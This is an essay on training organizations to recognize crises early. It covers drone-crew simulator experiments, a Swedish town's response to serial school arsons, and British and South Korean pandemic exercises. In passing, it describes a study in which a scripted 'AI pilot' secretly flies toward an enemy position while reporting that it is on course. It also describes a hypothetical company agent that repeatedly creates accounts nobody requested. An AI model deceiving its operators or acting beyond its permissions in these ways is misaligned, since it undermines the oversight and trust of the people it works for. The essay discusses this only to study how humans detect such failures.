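The task requires people to exchange information at the right moment. In the version of the simulator the same research group used later, a navigator plans the route and tells the pilot about each target and its restrictions. The pilot and the photographer then agree on a height and speed that suit the camera. After taking the picture, the photographer tells the others whether it is good enough, and they move on or try again. If any of these messages fails to arrive, the crew can't finish the job in the usual way.

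In procedural training, crews repeat the standard procedure until they can follow it reliably. In cross-training, crew members also learn each other's jobs, so everyone understands what the others need. In perturbation training, trainers deliberately disrupt the crew while it is still learning. For example, they might cut the link between the photographer and the pilot and leave the crew to discover that messages can go through the navigator.

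The researchers divided 26 crews among the three methods. Each crew flew nine missions, three of which tested it with situations it had not met before. The crews that had trained with disruptions did significantly better than the others in two of the three tests. Cross-trained crews had the highest average in the third, and their understanding of how the team worked together improved. The procedural crews adapted least.

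According to ASU News' *Article on training adaptive teams earns professors, postdoc national recognition*, Nancy Cooke found the result somewhat surprising. Cross-training is so common that many people consider it the best way to train an adaptive team. Knowing one another's jobs helped the crews, but in two of three tests it helped less than having had to improvise before.

With fewer than ten crews per method on average, one or two unusually good crews could have affected the result. The result also fits the researchers' own, fairly modest explanation, which is that disruptions force a crew to vary the way it coordinates, and the new situations required the same kind of variation. The crews had therefore practised what the tests demanded, though not the particular events. This is transfer between missions in the same simulator, so the experiment can't support Cooke's claim to ASU News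 that the training makes teams "highly adaptable in any situation that comes their way".

The same laboratory found that familiarity among teammates can make crews less flexible. The Association for Psychological Science's *Better Teamwork Comes From Facing Challenges* describes an experiment in which three-person crews learned to fly the drone and came back for a second session, some with the same teammates and others with new ones. The mixed crews coped better with unexpected problems and soon became as proficient as the crews that had stayed together. In *Team coordination dynamics* (2010), the researchers call this result non-intuitive. It is encouraging for crisis management, where people from different departments often have to work together at short notice, but everyone in the mixed crews already knew the simulator. An organization that always sends the same managers to its exercises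 might do better to change the group occasionally.

Procedures are still useful. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on teams that include AI systems, notes that organizations often use procedural training where the workload is high and departing from the standard method can have serious consequences, as in emergency medicine. In *Coordination restructuring in team training*, researchers followed emergency medical teams before and after training. They found that the best teams also went through disordered periods, in which they combined standard routines with speaking up and monitoring the situation. The weaker teams showed less initiative. A routine frees attention for the unfamiliar part of the problem, much as the Soviet trainers intended in chess, but it becomes a handicap when a crew has never practised anything else.

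In a dissertation on how teams adapt, Georganta similarly found that teams with earlier experience of adapting reached a decision faster in a new task. But the central comparison between training methods still relies heavily on those 26 crews. David (2026) argues that disruption prepares teams better than procedural training, and cites the 2010 experiment as the evidence.

### A crew member posing as a machine

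In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) used the drone simulator to study teams of people and machines. In each of 30 crews, two participants worked with what they believed was an AI pilot. The pilot was a person in another room who followed a script and made mistakes on purpose.

After their training, the crews flew five 40-minute missions. The first went smoothly. The other four included equipment failures, such as a blank screen or a broken link, and pilot failures, such as repeatedly asking for information the crew had already sent or applying the wrong speed and height. In the last mission, the pilot headed for an enemy position while sending messages as if the drone were on course. The crew had ten minutes to notice this and report it to an intelligence contact. This recognition task resembles the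 kind of AI crisis in which a system's own messages can't be trusted.

Ten crews received basic training. Another ten received what the researchers called coordination training, which was the same except for a few added lines about sharing information and a change in the pilot's behaviour during one practice mission. If a crew member was slow to pass on something important, this pilot asked for it after 20 seconds instead of 60, and also sent his own information earlier. The last ten crews heard that the AI was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that they would need to be persistent with it.

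The researchers expected the prompt pilot to help crews with equipment failures, but crews that had flown with it handled broken equipment no better than crews with basic training, although they overcame more of the AI's failures. The researchers expected the warning to help with the AI's failures, but the warned crews did no better than those with basic training. After the final mission, the warned crews reported more trust in the pilot on a single question, although a longer questionnaire found no clear difference.

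A habit of sharing information early apparently made crews better at handling the AI's mistakes, but telling them that it makes mistakes did not. One plausible reason is that when the navigator keeps everyone informed about the route, the photographer can notice if the pilot is going somewhere else. Still, the researchers had not predicted this. Each group also had only ten crews facing three AI failures each, or 30 chances in total, so a few lucky or unlucky crews could have changed the result.

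The experiment doesn't replicate the 2010 result, because nobody disrupted the crews during training. Johnson and colleagues intended their method as an alternative to perturbation training. Their pilot also had a limited vocabulary and failed in ways a script could specify. A more fluent AI system's errors may be harder to notice, because it can give convincing reasons for them.

The National Academies left open whether methods that work for human teams also work for teams that include AI. They suggested that perturbation training might suit such teams, and that people should train with both accurate and inaccurate AI. People who have practised only with a faulty system have no reason to learn when not to intervene. Organizers may still leave out the accurate AI, because an hour in which nothing fails looks like a waste of time.

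### How much of the gain comes from feedback

The captains at Fort Knox received repeated practice, a coach and a comparison with experts together. Their improvement might have come more from the feedback than from anything particular about vignettes. If so, an organization could keep its usual exercises and improve the discussion afterwards.

Armies call that discussion an after-action review. After an exercise or operation, the participants go through what happened and work out what they should do differently. The National Academies cite a 2013 meta-analysis of such reviews, by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli, among the work showing that team training has consistently positive results. Feedback is therefore a serious rival explanation. A little evidence for it comes from the 143 untrained officers, who got no feedback on their three vignettes and stopped improving after the second.

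To separate the two, researchers would have to show several groups the same films. One group could watch them and write lists, a second could also see the experts' indicators, and a third could have the coached discussion as well. Shadrick and Lussier gave everyone all three parts, so their results don't show which part was worth the money. This matters because the films are cheap to show again and good coaches are scarce.

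The timing of feedback also matters. Lussier and Shadrick observe that in a realistic Army exercise, officers usually hear what they did wrong in a review at the end and cannot try again for some time. In deliberate practice, they repeat the task at once. If a company holds only one tabletop exercise a year, its managers may forget the lessons of even an excellent review before the next one. The company could instead stop the exercise after the first half hour, discuss how the managers had read the early reports, and run that half hour again with different facts. The managers would see less of the crisis but get to practice its beginning two or three times.

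### From a crew to an organization

Even a perfect experiment with captains or drone crews would not show whether such training works in a large company. A captain at Fort Knox worked on his own list, and a drone crew has three people who can all message each other. The crew has one task and soon finds out whether its photograph is good. In a large company, the person who sees the first sign may be four levels below the person who can act on it, and she may never learn whether the odd thing she reported last month was important.

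One reason for optimism is that communication habits may spread between colleagues, in which case an organization might not have to train everyone. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, one prompt teammate in one practice mission seems to have changed how the whole crew communicated for the rest of the day. Bad habits may spread too. In earlier work in the same simulator, crews that flew with an AI pilot of limited ability began to share less information with each other. But these crews had only three members and spent a day together, and nobody knows how far the effect would spread in a company of five thousand.

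In a hierarchy, one person's skill can also make little difference. Suppose a warning has to pass through four people before it reaches someone who can switch a system off, and each passes on 80% of the real warnings they receive. If their mistakes are independent, 0.8⁴ or 41% of real warnings arrive. In the earlier example of five real crises a year, warnings of about two would get through. Training the technician at the bottom to pass on 95% raises the figure only to 49%, while training all four people to that standard raises it to 81%.

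The company could instead let any of the four raise the alarm alone, as long as they all see the same reports. Almost no crisis would then get past everyone. But if each of them wrongly escalates 5% of harmless reports, the four together would escalate almost 19%, raising the number of false alarms from 50 a year to about 185. The benefit would also be smaller than the calculation suggests, because colleagues' mistakes are not independent, and people who have had the same training and heard the same harmless explanations are likely to overlook the same crisis.

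## A Swedish town that raised the alarm quickly in an exercise and slowly in a real crisis

Unlike a drone crew, a town council has a hierarchy. Its departments run their own affairs, and its leaders rely on them to report trouble. In 2006 van Laere and colleagues followed a Swedish municipality of 50,000 people, which they call Traintown, through two exercises and a series of arson attacks on its nursery schools. The town went to its highest level of alarm after two hours in the second exercise, but only on the seventeenth day of the real crisis.

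Traintown had ten departments, and the head of each reported to a separate committee of politicians. In normal times, the municipality director, the senior official at the town hall, was not the department heads' superior. Swedish policy favours this arrangement even in emergencies, because it holds that people should keep their usual duties and deal with a crisis as close to its origin as possible. The law lets a crisis committee of politicians take over in an "extraordinary event", according to *Municipalities*, a page on Krisinformation.se, Sweden's official emergency information site. Municipalities have no common standard for deciding when an event is extraordinary. Swedish Defence University's *Susanne Hede* (2019) describes a study in which Hede surveyed and interviewed many municipal leaders and found them divided on the question.

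### The two exercises

The town hired a consultant to revise its crisis plans and train about 50 politicians, managers and information staff. In an early session, the managers discussed an approaching snowstorm and raised a hand when they wanted to take their first measures. The head of schools was first, two days before the storm was due. Other organizations could easily copy this exercise, which lets colleagues compare how much evidence each of them needs before acting. However, the storm in Traintown's scenario did arrive, so no early response could turn out to be a false alarm.

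The two main exercises lasted two days each, and the players knew about both in advance. The first, in March, simulated a snowstorm and focused on starting up the crisis organization. The consultant often stopped play to coach people, and he spent the whole first day on the information group. This group had to collect news, describe the situation to the managers and inform the public, but its members worked in different departments and had few shared routines. The exercise exposed equipment that did not work, politicians who got too involved in details, and a passive director. The consultant discussed this privately with the director, who took a firmer role in the next exercise.

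In May the players learned that many people in the town were ill. They raised the alarm to the highest level after two hours, acting on incomplete signs, as recognition requires. They found the likely source, polluted water, only after six hours. But the information group took so long over its first situation report that the managers began to act without it. The information staff felt that the managers were slow to make decisions the staff could pass on to the public. On the second day the staff changed the advice from boiling the water to not using it for food or drink at all, without the managers' approval. The consultant also had to remind the managers several times to think ahead, which was the theme of the exercise.

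The players had set aside two days for the exercise, so raising the alarm early and calling in the whole organization took nobody away from other work.

### The fires

About three months later, somebody began setting fire to the town's wooden nursery schools at night.

| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1, early morning | Fire destroyed one school |
| 14, early morning | Fire destroyed a second school |
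| 15, late evening | Two attempts caused no major damage |
| 17, early morning | Fire destroyed a third school |
| 45, early morning | One attempt caused no major damage |

The school department and the technical services department, which was responsible for buildings and security, performed very well. They planned for the next fire, for example by working out who would look after the children. Some people from the central organization helped on days 1, 2, 14, 15 and 16, but the town did not fully alert it until day 17.

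By then the information group had more than two weeks of events to catch up on, and it could not give the managers an adequate situation report. The director, without a full crisis staff, was busy with operational matters and struggled to find time to think about how the fires might escalate. Van Laere and colleagues plausibly attribute both problems to the late start, but both had also appeared in the water exercise, when the alarm came early. An alarm on day 14 would have given the information group three more days, but it would not have made the group faster at writing reports.

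The departments expected more fires, and people at the town hall had known about them since the first day. But nobody declared that the fires had become a crisis for the whole municipality.

### How late was the alarm?

A full alarm would have been hard to justify after the first fire, because towns that called in their whole crisis organization after every school arson would mostly be raising false alarms. *Anlagda skolbränder*, a research summary from Sweden's fire protection association, Brandskyddsföreningen, reports that at least half of Swedish school fires are deliberate, often set by people under 18. A later Swedish report, *Anlagd brand i skolor och förskolor* (2020), suggests that Sweden has one of the highest rates of school arson per inhabitant in the world.

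The second fire was much stronger evidence. Suppose that a town of this size loses a nursery school to fire once in 20 years, that one such fire in 50 is set by an arsonist who will strike again, and that this arsonist has an even chance of destroying another school within two weeks. The chance of an unrelated fire destroying one in that time is only about 0.2%. A second fire within two weeks then raises the probability of a serial arsonist from 2% to about 84%. These inputs are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend closely on them. If only one fire in 500 were the start of a series, the probability would still rise to about a third, and the two attempts on the following evening would leave little doubt.

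A fair estimate of the delay is therefore about three days, from day 14 to day 17, although it looks like sixteen days to someone who already knows how the series continued.

### Crises that build in steps

The fires resemble what crisis researchers call a creeping crisis. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines it as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and across places. Smaller events foreshadow it, political and public attention to it varies, and the authorities do too little about it.

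The definition combines the damage a threat could do with the attention people pay to it, and the two can change at different speeds. After an earthquake, both rise at once. In a creeping crisis, the potential damage grows in steps, none of which looks decisive, and attention may lag behind until some tipping point. Boin and colleagues add that if the authorities deal effectively with an early symptom, people may stop paying attention while the underlying threat continues to grow.

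This could explain why Traintown's departments did well while the central organization was slow. After each fire, staff found somewhere for the children to go, which solved the immediate problem. One burnt school had not been a crisis for the whole town, so a second was another problem that people already knew how to handle. An AI incident could build the same way. In the software company from earlier, the technician might delete an account that the agent had created, close the ticket, and do the same the following week. Her managers would see a list of solved problems, and the better she did her job, the less reason they would have to ask why the agent kept creating accounts.

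The concept fits Traintown only loosely, however. Its creators had much larger and slower threats in mind, and Swedish Defence University's *Imagining the consequences of creeping crises* (2021) lists climate change, pandemics and drug-resistant bacteria among them. Traintown's fires lasted only 45 days, and people are unlikely to overlook a burning nursery school. The resemblance is that the danger came in steps, and a threshold that depends on a single dramatic event will not work well in such cases.

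### Other explanations

The town may have raised the alarm faster in the water exercise than after the nursery school fire because the events were different, rather than because it failed to apply in real life what it had learned in exercises. In the water exercise, many people were ill at the same time and nobody knew why, so no single department could deal with it alone. After the fire, everyone knew which departments were responsible. A sensible manager with no crisis training might also have called for central help sooner in the exercise than after the fire.

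An earlier incident supports this explanation. In January, before either exercise, a national tabloid's website reported that a bus from Traintown had been in a fatal accident 200 kilometres away. A small crisis group formed and worked from the director's office. Hours later, the group learned that a local company owned the bus but few of the passengers came from the town. Staff found the work chaotic because they had no routines, but they had responded to an unclear report of a real event without waiting for the facts. The town may have been quicker to respond to sudden events than to gradual ones, whether real or invented. One bus accident, one polluted water supply and one series of fires are too few cases to be sure.

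The consultant had planned an unannounced third exercise for October. It would have tested recognition better than the first two, because the players would not have arrived expecting a crisis. The town cancelled it because of the fires.

The departments may not have needed the central organization any earlier. Under Swedish policy, the people closest to a crisis should handle it, and here they did. The problems that van Laere and colleagues describe affected the information group and the director, and there is no evidence that an earlier alarm would have saved the third school. The reason to raise the alarm earlier was to prepare for what might happen next. The school department could plan for another fire at a nursery school, but it had no particular reason to plan for one at a home for the elderly. Someone overseeing the whole town needed time to consider that possibility, and the director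 did not have it.

The researchers worked with the consultant and the town throughout the year, shared their views with both, and acknowledge that they deliberately influenced the training they were studying. They argued with the consultant about whether he should point out the town's shortcomings more forcefully, and he insisted on balancing criticism with encouragement. This involvement gave them a more detailed view of the exercises and the fires than outsiders usually get. But it also means they had helped prepare the people they were judging when they concluded that the departments did very well and the central organization started late.

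### From one alarm to several phases

After the fires, the town discussed at length why it had raised the alarm so quickly over the water and so slowly over the schools. It replaced its all-or-nothing alarm with more clearly defined phases that escalate gradually. The municipal council approved the new crisis plans in December.

Under an all-or-nothing alarm, the decision-maker must either do nothing centrally or pull dozens of people away from their work, and most people will wait until they are sure. If the alarm has phases, the first step can be small enough to take on weak evidence. After the first fire, for example, one information officer might start a log. After the second, the whole information group might begin work and a deputy might take over the director's operational tasks. If a third school burned, the situation report would already exist and the full alarm would be a smaller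 step. The town would have lost a few days of staff time if the second fire turned out to be a coincidence.

Phases also make false alarms less disruptive, but someone still has to decide when to move up. A group may stay in the first phase for the same reason the town stayed at zero: each new fire is only slightly worse than the last.

It is unknown whether the phases worked in Traintown. Van Laere and colleagues thought the town needed more practice before the new procedure would become established. They also observed that staff had put more effort into finishing the plans than into discussing the lessons of the fires together. The town committed to at least another year of training and research.

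### What the same researchers did next

Joeri van Laere continued to work with Swedish municipalities, and his *Wandering Through Crisis and Everyday Organizing* (2013) draws on six years of this research. It describes confusion and debate about what to call a crisis, when everyday work ends and who is involved. Van Laere found strong connections between crisis and normal work, which textbooks separate sharply, and he urged researchers to rely less on hindsight. His findings weaken the simplest reading of his earlier study, that the fires were plainly a crisis and the town was plainly late. They also make recognition harder to measure, because researchers can't count hits and false alarms until people agree on which events were crises. When events unfold gradually, people may still disagree after they are over.

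The research eventually covered more than a hundred exercises in twelve municipalities over ten years. Magnusson, Venemyr and colleagues report in *Digitalizing Crisis Management Training* that van Laere and Lindblom concluded that municipalities need a continuous programme of varied exercises. Staff should first learn their roles, then build skills, and finally learn to evaluate themselves and adapt. Karlstad University's *Lessons from over 100 crisis management trainings in Swedish municipalities*, a summary of a talk on this work, recommends that facilitators coach people during exercises and focus on learning rather than grading. Nervous staff will probably learn more that way. But a trainer who keeps no scores can't tell whether people have become better at recognizing a crisis or only more comfortable in exercises.

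Ordinary scenario exercises can still change how a municipality works. Norwegian SciTech News' *Why municipalities need to conduct more cybersecurity exercises* (2026) reports that two Norwegian municipalities created new roles to coordinate their IT and crisis management teams after a series of cybersecurity exercises. Participants also discovered that they had been wrong about which systems were critical. One said, "We thought we knew what was important. But actually we didn't." The new roles are a more solid result than participants' impressions, and they came from rehearsing the response to a crisis that everyone knew about.

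Most municipalities also keep to that format because their resources are limited. Magnusson and colleagues interviewed 19 people from 16 Swedish and Norwegian organizations that handle crises. The interviewees wanted more training but lacked the time and money, and in smaller municipalities one safety coordinator, sometimes part-time, may have to organize all of it. Planners also admitted that they often start writing the scenario, and so choose a crisis, before deciding what the exercise is for.

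## British and South Korean pandemic exercises before Covid-19

Traintown practised for a snowstorm and polluted water, and then faced an arsonist. Governments also have to choose their exercises without knowing which crisis will come. In 2016 the British government held a very large exercise on pandemic influenza. On 17 December 2019 a group of South Korean specialists rehearsed an outbreak of an unknown pneumonia brought from China. Two weeks later, officials in Wuhan announced an outbreak of pneumonia with no known cause, which turned out to be Covid-19. The South Korean exercise is a strong example of the value of rehearsing a specific scenario.

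### Exercise Cygnus

Before Covid-19, pandemic influenza topped the National Risk Register, the British government's list of the worst emergencies the country might face. The official pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza. Focusing on influenza was reasonable, because it had caused the most recent pandemic, in 2009.

Exercise Cygnus tested these plans from 18 to 20 October 2016. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), more than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health service, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons, among others. They worked from their usual offices where possible, phoned and emailed each other, and prepared for four simulated meetings of the government's emergency committee.

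Exercise Cygnus began in week seven of a fictional influenza pandemic. In the scenario, up to half the population would catch the virus, 200,000 to 400,000 more people than usual might die, and the vaccine the government had ordered was not yet available. British plans divided an influenza pandemic into detection, assessment, treatment, escalation and recovery. Cygnus concentrated on treatment and escalation, so participants did not have to detect the pandemic. Planners in the participating organizations had received a draft of the scenario nine months earlier. Before the exercise began, all participants also received a briefing pack with forecasts close to the government's worst case.

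Cygnet, a preparatory tabletop exercise in August, was set in week four of the same pandemic, when scientists did not yet have enough data to model the disease. The organizers told players to assume a moderate pandemic in the first session and a severe one in the second, so players did not practise judging severity from incomplete signs. The discussion still led to a request that Public Health England list the steps it would take to describe a new disease, say how long each would take, and look for ways to shorten them.

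Cygnus was a useful test of the response. Public Health England concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", and drew 22 lessons. Some plans referred to organizations that no longer existed. Hospitals intended to free up beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could look after them. Players also discussed mass burials and the rationing of treatment without any evidence about how the public would react.

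The scenario left out the early stage of a pandemic, when a government might still contain it. In an October 2020 statement republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2020), the government acknowledged that Cygnus was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways to prevent widespread transmission. By week seven, with half the population expected to fall ill, tracing each patient's contacts has little point. Because the disease was influenza, the players also had stockpiled antiviral drugs and the prospect of a vaccine. Neither existed for a new coronavirus, so governments would depend much more on testing and isolation.

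Influenza remained at the top of the risk register afterwards, according to documents released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). In September 2018 NHS England sponsored another influenza exercise, Pica, to cover family doctors and other primary care, which Cygnus had left out.

### Exercise Alice

*Seven Secret Pandemic Reports (including Alice)*, from the campaign website Cygnus Reports, presents reports from seven exercises that the British government ran between 2015 and 2018, on diseases including Ebola and Lassa fever. Exercise Alice was the closest to Covid-19. It dealt with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that had killed more than a third of its known patients.

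Alice was a one-day tabletop exercise in London on 15 February 2016, eight months before Cygnus. England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, had asked for it, and 32 people took part. Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016) describes a scenario in which 60 travellers return from Saudi Arabia, apparently well. Ten days later, three of them each go to a different hospital with flu-like symptoms, when the emergency departments are full of people with similar symptoms.

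This is an excellent recognition problem, because each hospital sees one patient who resembles dozens of others, and no doctor sees all three. But the players did not have to solve it, because they next learned that doctors had checked the patients' travel histories, suspected MERS and started to trace contacts. Later in the day there were 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts, and the discussion turned to managing them.

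South Korea's MERS outbreak in 2015 showed how much harm a late diagnosis can do. That May, a man who had recently been in the Middle East visited several hospitals before anyone diagnosed him. The disease spread, mostly inside hospitals, and 186 people caught it and 38 died. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people.

Alice's players had many questions about that outbreak, mostly about the response, such as how quarantine had worked and whether to screen travellers at airports. They could not agree on whether Britain should force patients' contacts into quarantine or ask them to isolate at home. The exercise ended with 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea, a plan for taking samples in the community and a live database of contacts. In the published list, the column for who should carry out each action is blank. All 21 participants who returned a feedback form agreed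 that the exercise had achieved its aim.

Six years later, someone asked in a freedom of information request what had become of the 12 actions. The UK Health Security Agency, which had taken over this work, replied that four of them had not been within Public Health England's remit (*Freedom of Information requests*, 2022). It did not name any briefing paper on South Korea. It pointed to published guidance on community sampling and said that officials would decide the scale of sampling during an incident.

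The reply also contains evidence that Alice was useful. In August 2018 a patient brought MERS into the country, and the protocols written after the exercise worked. But one imported case was a much easier test than the 50 in the scenario. The agency added that laboratories were well rehearsed in scaling up across a range of outbreaks. By the time of the reply, Britain had already halted widespread community testing for Covid-19 because it lacked laboratory capacity.

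### What South Korea practised

After MERS, South Korea prepared for unknown diseases. *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, describes a laboratory task force that the agency set up in 2018. Its members sorted infectious diseases into five groups by symptoms: respiratory, hemorrhagic (bleeding), rash, neurological and diarrheal. For each group, they wrote a procedure for ruling out known causes. A patient with unexplained pneumonia, for example, would be tested for 31 pathogens: 16 viruses, 14 bacteria and a fungus. If all the tests were negative, the cause might be a new pathogen.

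These procedures are about as specific as the habits Lussier and Shadrick wanted to teach Army officers. An instruction to watch for new diseases would have been too vague for laboratory staff to act on, and a plan for MERS would have been useful only against MERS. The software company could copy the method by grouping incidents by what its technician sees, such as accounts nobody asked for or gaps in the logs, and listing the known causes to rule out for each. If she ruled out every cause on the list, she would have a reason to call for help.

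In September 2018, the task force began preparing a tabletop exercise about a new coronavirus, which it held in December 2019. About two dozen specialists took part, according to Shin's *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment*, a Reuters story based partly on an undisclosed government document. In the scenario, a South Korean family develops pneumonia after a trip to China, where an unidentified disease has appeared. The disease then spreads to the family's colleagues and to medical workers, according to the version of the story in The Japan Times (2020).

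This exercise came closer to testing recognition than Cygnus or Alice did. The players knew there was an outbreak but had to work out how to find its cause. They did not have to pick the family out from a ward full of ordinary pneumonia patients, the step at which South Korean hospitals had failed in 2015.

Accounts differ on what the exercise produced. According to Reuters, the experts developed the procedure for finding the pathogen in response to the scenario. Kim and colleagues, who describe their own agency's work, date the procedure to 2018. They write that the exercise showed the procedure lacked a test for coronaviruses in general, including ones that normally infect animals. Their account is probably more accurate because it is more detailed and less flattering to the exercise.

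A PCR test copies a chosen stretch of a virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. The stretch usually belongs to one known virus, so the test can't find a virus that nobody has described. The missing general test instead copies part of a gene that varies little from one coronavirus to another. A coronavirus that causes common colds would also give a positive result, so the laboratory then reads the genetic sequence of the copied fragments to identify the virus.

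### From the exercise to a national test

Wuhan made its announcement on 31 December 2019. On 3 January 2020, the task force decided to test any suspected South Korean cases by the existing procedure and to add the general coronavirus test. Kim and colleagues attribute the addition to their experience in the exercise and to reports that a new coronavirus might be responsible.

The government also raised its alert level to blue on 3 January, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *The current COVID-19 situation and response measures in Republic of Korea* (2020). It moved to yellow on 20 January, when the laboratory confirmed the first case, to orange on 28 January, and to red on 23 February, after a large cluster of infections. Traintown adopted phases like these only after its fires. Because it had several levels, South Korea could take a first step 17 days before its first confirmed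 case.

The first suspected patient arrived from China on 7 January, three weeks after the exercise, and the agency took samples the same day. (Reuters puts the start of testing at 9 January.) Tests for 34 pathogens were negative, and she recovered. Over the next two weeks the laboratory tested ten more people. Of the 11 patients, seven had ordinary infections, mainly influenza, and three had illnesses with no identifiable cause. The remaining patient was a traveller from Wuhan whom quarantine staff had found with a fever at Incheon airport on 19 January. Her general coronavirus test was positive, and genetic fragments from her sample matched the genome of the new virus, which China had released a week earlier. Without that genome, the laboratory could still have shown that she had an unfamiliar coronavirus, but it could not have linked her illness so firmly to the Wuhan outbreak.

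On 17 January, the agency introduced the general test in seven of South Korea's 18 regional public laboratories. Before using it on patients, the laboratories had to pass a check on four samples, two containing an ordinary coronavirus and two containing no respiratory virus. This was a small recognition drill that included harmless cases, so a laboratory that called everything positive would have failed. One that guessed at random would have got all four right only one time in 16. The seven laboratories began testing on 22 January and the other 11 two days later. By 30 January, South Korea had tested 500 people and found seven cases.

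South Korea used this general test for only about three weeks at the central laboratory and about one week at the regional ones. On 13 January the World Health Organization had shared a method for detecting the new virus specifically, which removed the need to read the fragments of each positive sample. The South Korean agency adapted it, and all 18 regional laboratories had it by 31 January. By 9 March, 118 institutions, including 95 hospitals, could run a total of about 20,000 tests a day using the newer method and commercial kits.

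### How much was luck

The timing of South Korea's exercise was clearly partly luck. If a country holds one exercise a year on a new coronavirus, the chance that it falls within the two weeks before a real outbreak is about 4%. But if the specialists had held theirs in December 2018, they would probably have found the same gap and had a year to fill it. South Korea was lucky mainly to have held the exercise before the outbreak at all. The British government postponed Cygnus from 2014 to 2016 because of Ebola, and a delay of even one month would have made the South Korean exercise too late.

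South Korea's choice of a coronavirus was less a matter of luck. SARS and MERS, two of the most alarming new diseases of the previous twenty years, were both coronaviruses, and a recent MERS outbreak had frightened the whole country. Britain's most recent pandemic was the influenza of 2009, and some of the local organizations in Cygnus still relied on what their staff remembered of it. Each government had rehearsed for a disease like the one in its last bad outbreak, and Covid-19 happened to resemble South Korea's.

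The exercise also came too late to account for most of the 20,000 tests a day, which earlier reforms made possible. It took place only 17 days before the decision to start testing, which is enough time for specialists to design a test but not to build a network of regional laboratories or pass a law. South Korea had introduced emergency approval for test kits after MERS, and regulators used it in 2020 to let private companies supply hospitals. The task force and its procedures also existed before the exercise.

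The general coronavirus test came out of the exercise, but the task force might have added one in early January anyway, since reports already suggested a coronavirus. In that case, the exercise saved some days of discussion. Kim and colleagues consider the experience from the exercise essential, but they worked for the agency, which also paid for their study, and they had no laboratory without such an exercise for comparison.

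A more modest case for scenarios still holds. Experts had thought about the existing general procedure for more than a year, but they saw what was missing only when they worked through a scenario about a particular family with a particular illness.

### Why Britain struggled

Britain had a reliable Covid-19 test as early as January 2020, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a summary of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published on 19 November 2026. But the country's laboratories were poorly coordinated and could not process enough samples, so by March officials had stopped testing widely in the community for a time. In April the government began to open "Lighthouse" laboratories, large new centers for Covid-19 testing. The first opened in Milton Keynes on 9 April, according to evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

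| | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 20 January 2020 | 31 January 2020 |
| First working test | Early January | January |
| Testing in March | About 20,000 a day possible by 9 March | Widespread community testing halted |
| Expansion of laboratories | 118 institutions by 9 March | First Lighthouse laboratory on 9 April |

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* on 18 July 2024. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, found that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", according to Ireland's *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic* (2024). She criticized officials for planning for influenza but not for other pathogens such as coronaviruses. The inquiry concluded that better preparation might have reduced deaths and economic damage, according to The Independent's *Government’s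 ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*.

Much of this is persuasive, because a government that expects half the population to catch a virus whatever it does has little reason to pay for a system to test suspected patients and trace their contacts. But the right prediction would not have been enough. Public Health England had found after Cygnus that Britain was not ready for severe influenza either, and many of the weaknesses it listed, in social care, staff absence and school closures, also mattered for Covid-19. Senior officials had also already considered a coronavirus in Alice, four years before the pandemic.

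The inquiry also found that governments had not learned enough from past exercises and outbreaks. The British government disputes part of this. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A*, a note that accompanies the Cygnus report, states that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and took action on each. The government has at least one good example. After Cygnus, officials drafted an influenza bill, and in 2020 they quickly adapted it for Covid-19. Preparing for influenza had helped with a different disease, much as Grierson's 1905 war game would have helped with any war across the Channel.

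The government could act on many of the lessons from Cygnus without changing very much. One begins, "Further work is required to consider surge arrangements", and a few meetings would satisfy it. The South Korean exercise led to a specific test, so anyone could check whether the laboratory had it. Alice's actions were more concrete than most of those from Cygnus, but a third of them fell outside the remit of the agency that wrote the list. Thomas Schelling counted a similar problem, dangers that everyone leaves to somebody else, among the ingredients of surprise.

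Knowledge from the exercises may also have failed to reach the people who needed it. BBC's *Coronavirus*, a story about a later British exercise on MERS, quotes a critic who was surprised that the government's scientific advisers seemed unaware of that exercise in January and February 2020, or at least did not discuss it. But one of them, Chris Whitty, who was chief medical officer by then, had attended Alice.

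Lack of capacity best explains what went wrong with Britain's testing. Better-trained officials would still have run short of laboratories in March, and evidence to the inquiry describes a worldwide shortage of the chemicals that tests require. South Korea had to buy in the same market, but it had started earlier, and by early March five of its own companies were producing kits, according to Reuters.

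Still, capacity depends on what governments bought earlier, and they base those purchases partly on the crises they expect and the lessons they take seriously. If ministers had accepted in 2016 that a coronavirus was as likely as influenza, and had given someone the job and the money to prepare to test for it, Britain would probably have had more laboratories in 2020. So the choice of scenario mattered, mostly because it affected what the government built and much less because of what players learned to notice.

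The shortage of tests then made it harder to recognize how the crisis was developing. Britain knew in January that the virus had arrived, but after it stopped widespread community testing, policymakers had little information about how fast the virus was spreading or what symptoms it caused. Practice in reading early signs cannot make up for that kind of missing information.

Comparing Britain and South Korea can't fully separate the effect of South Korea's 17 December exercise from other causes. South Korea also had different laws, and its doctors and patients remembered the 2015 MERS outbreak. Either of these might have produced a quick response without the exercise.

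### Exercise Pegasus

Hallett recommended that the four governments of the UK hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage, "from the initial outbreak to multiple waves" (quoted in Scottish Government, 2026). The British government had already planned a large exercise, Pegasus, for the autumn of 2025.

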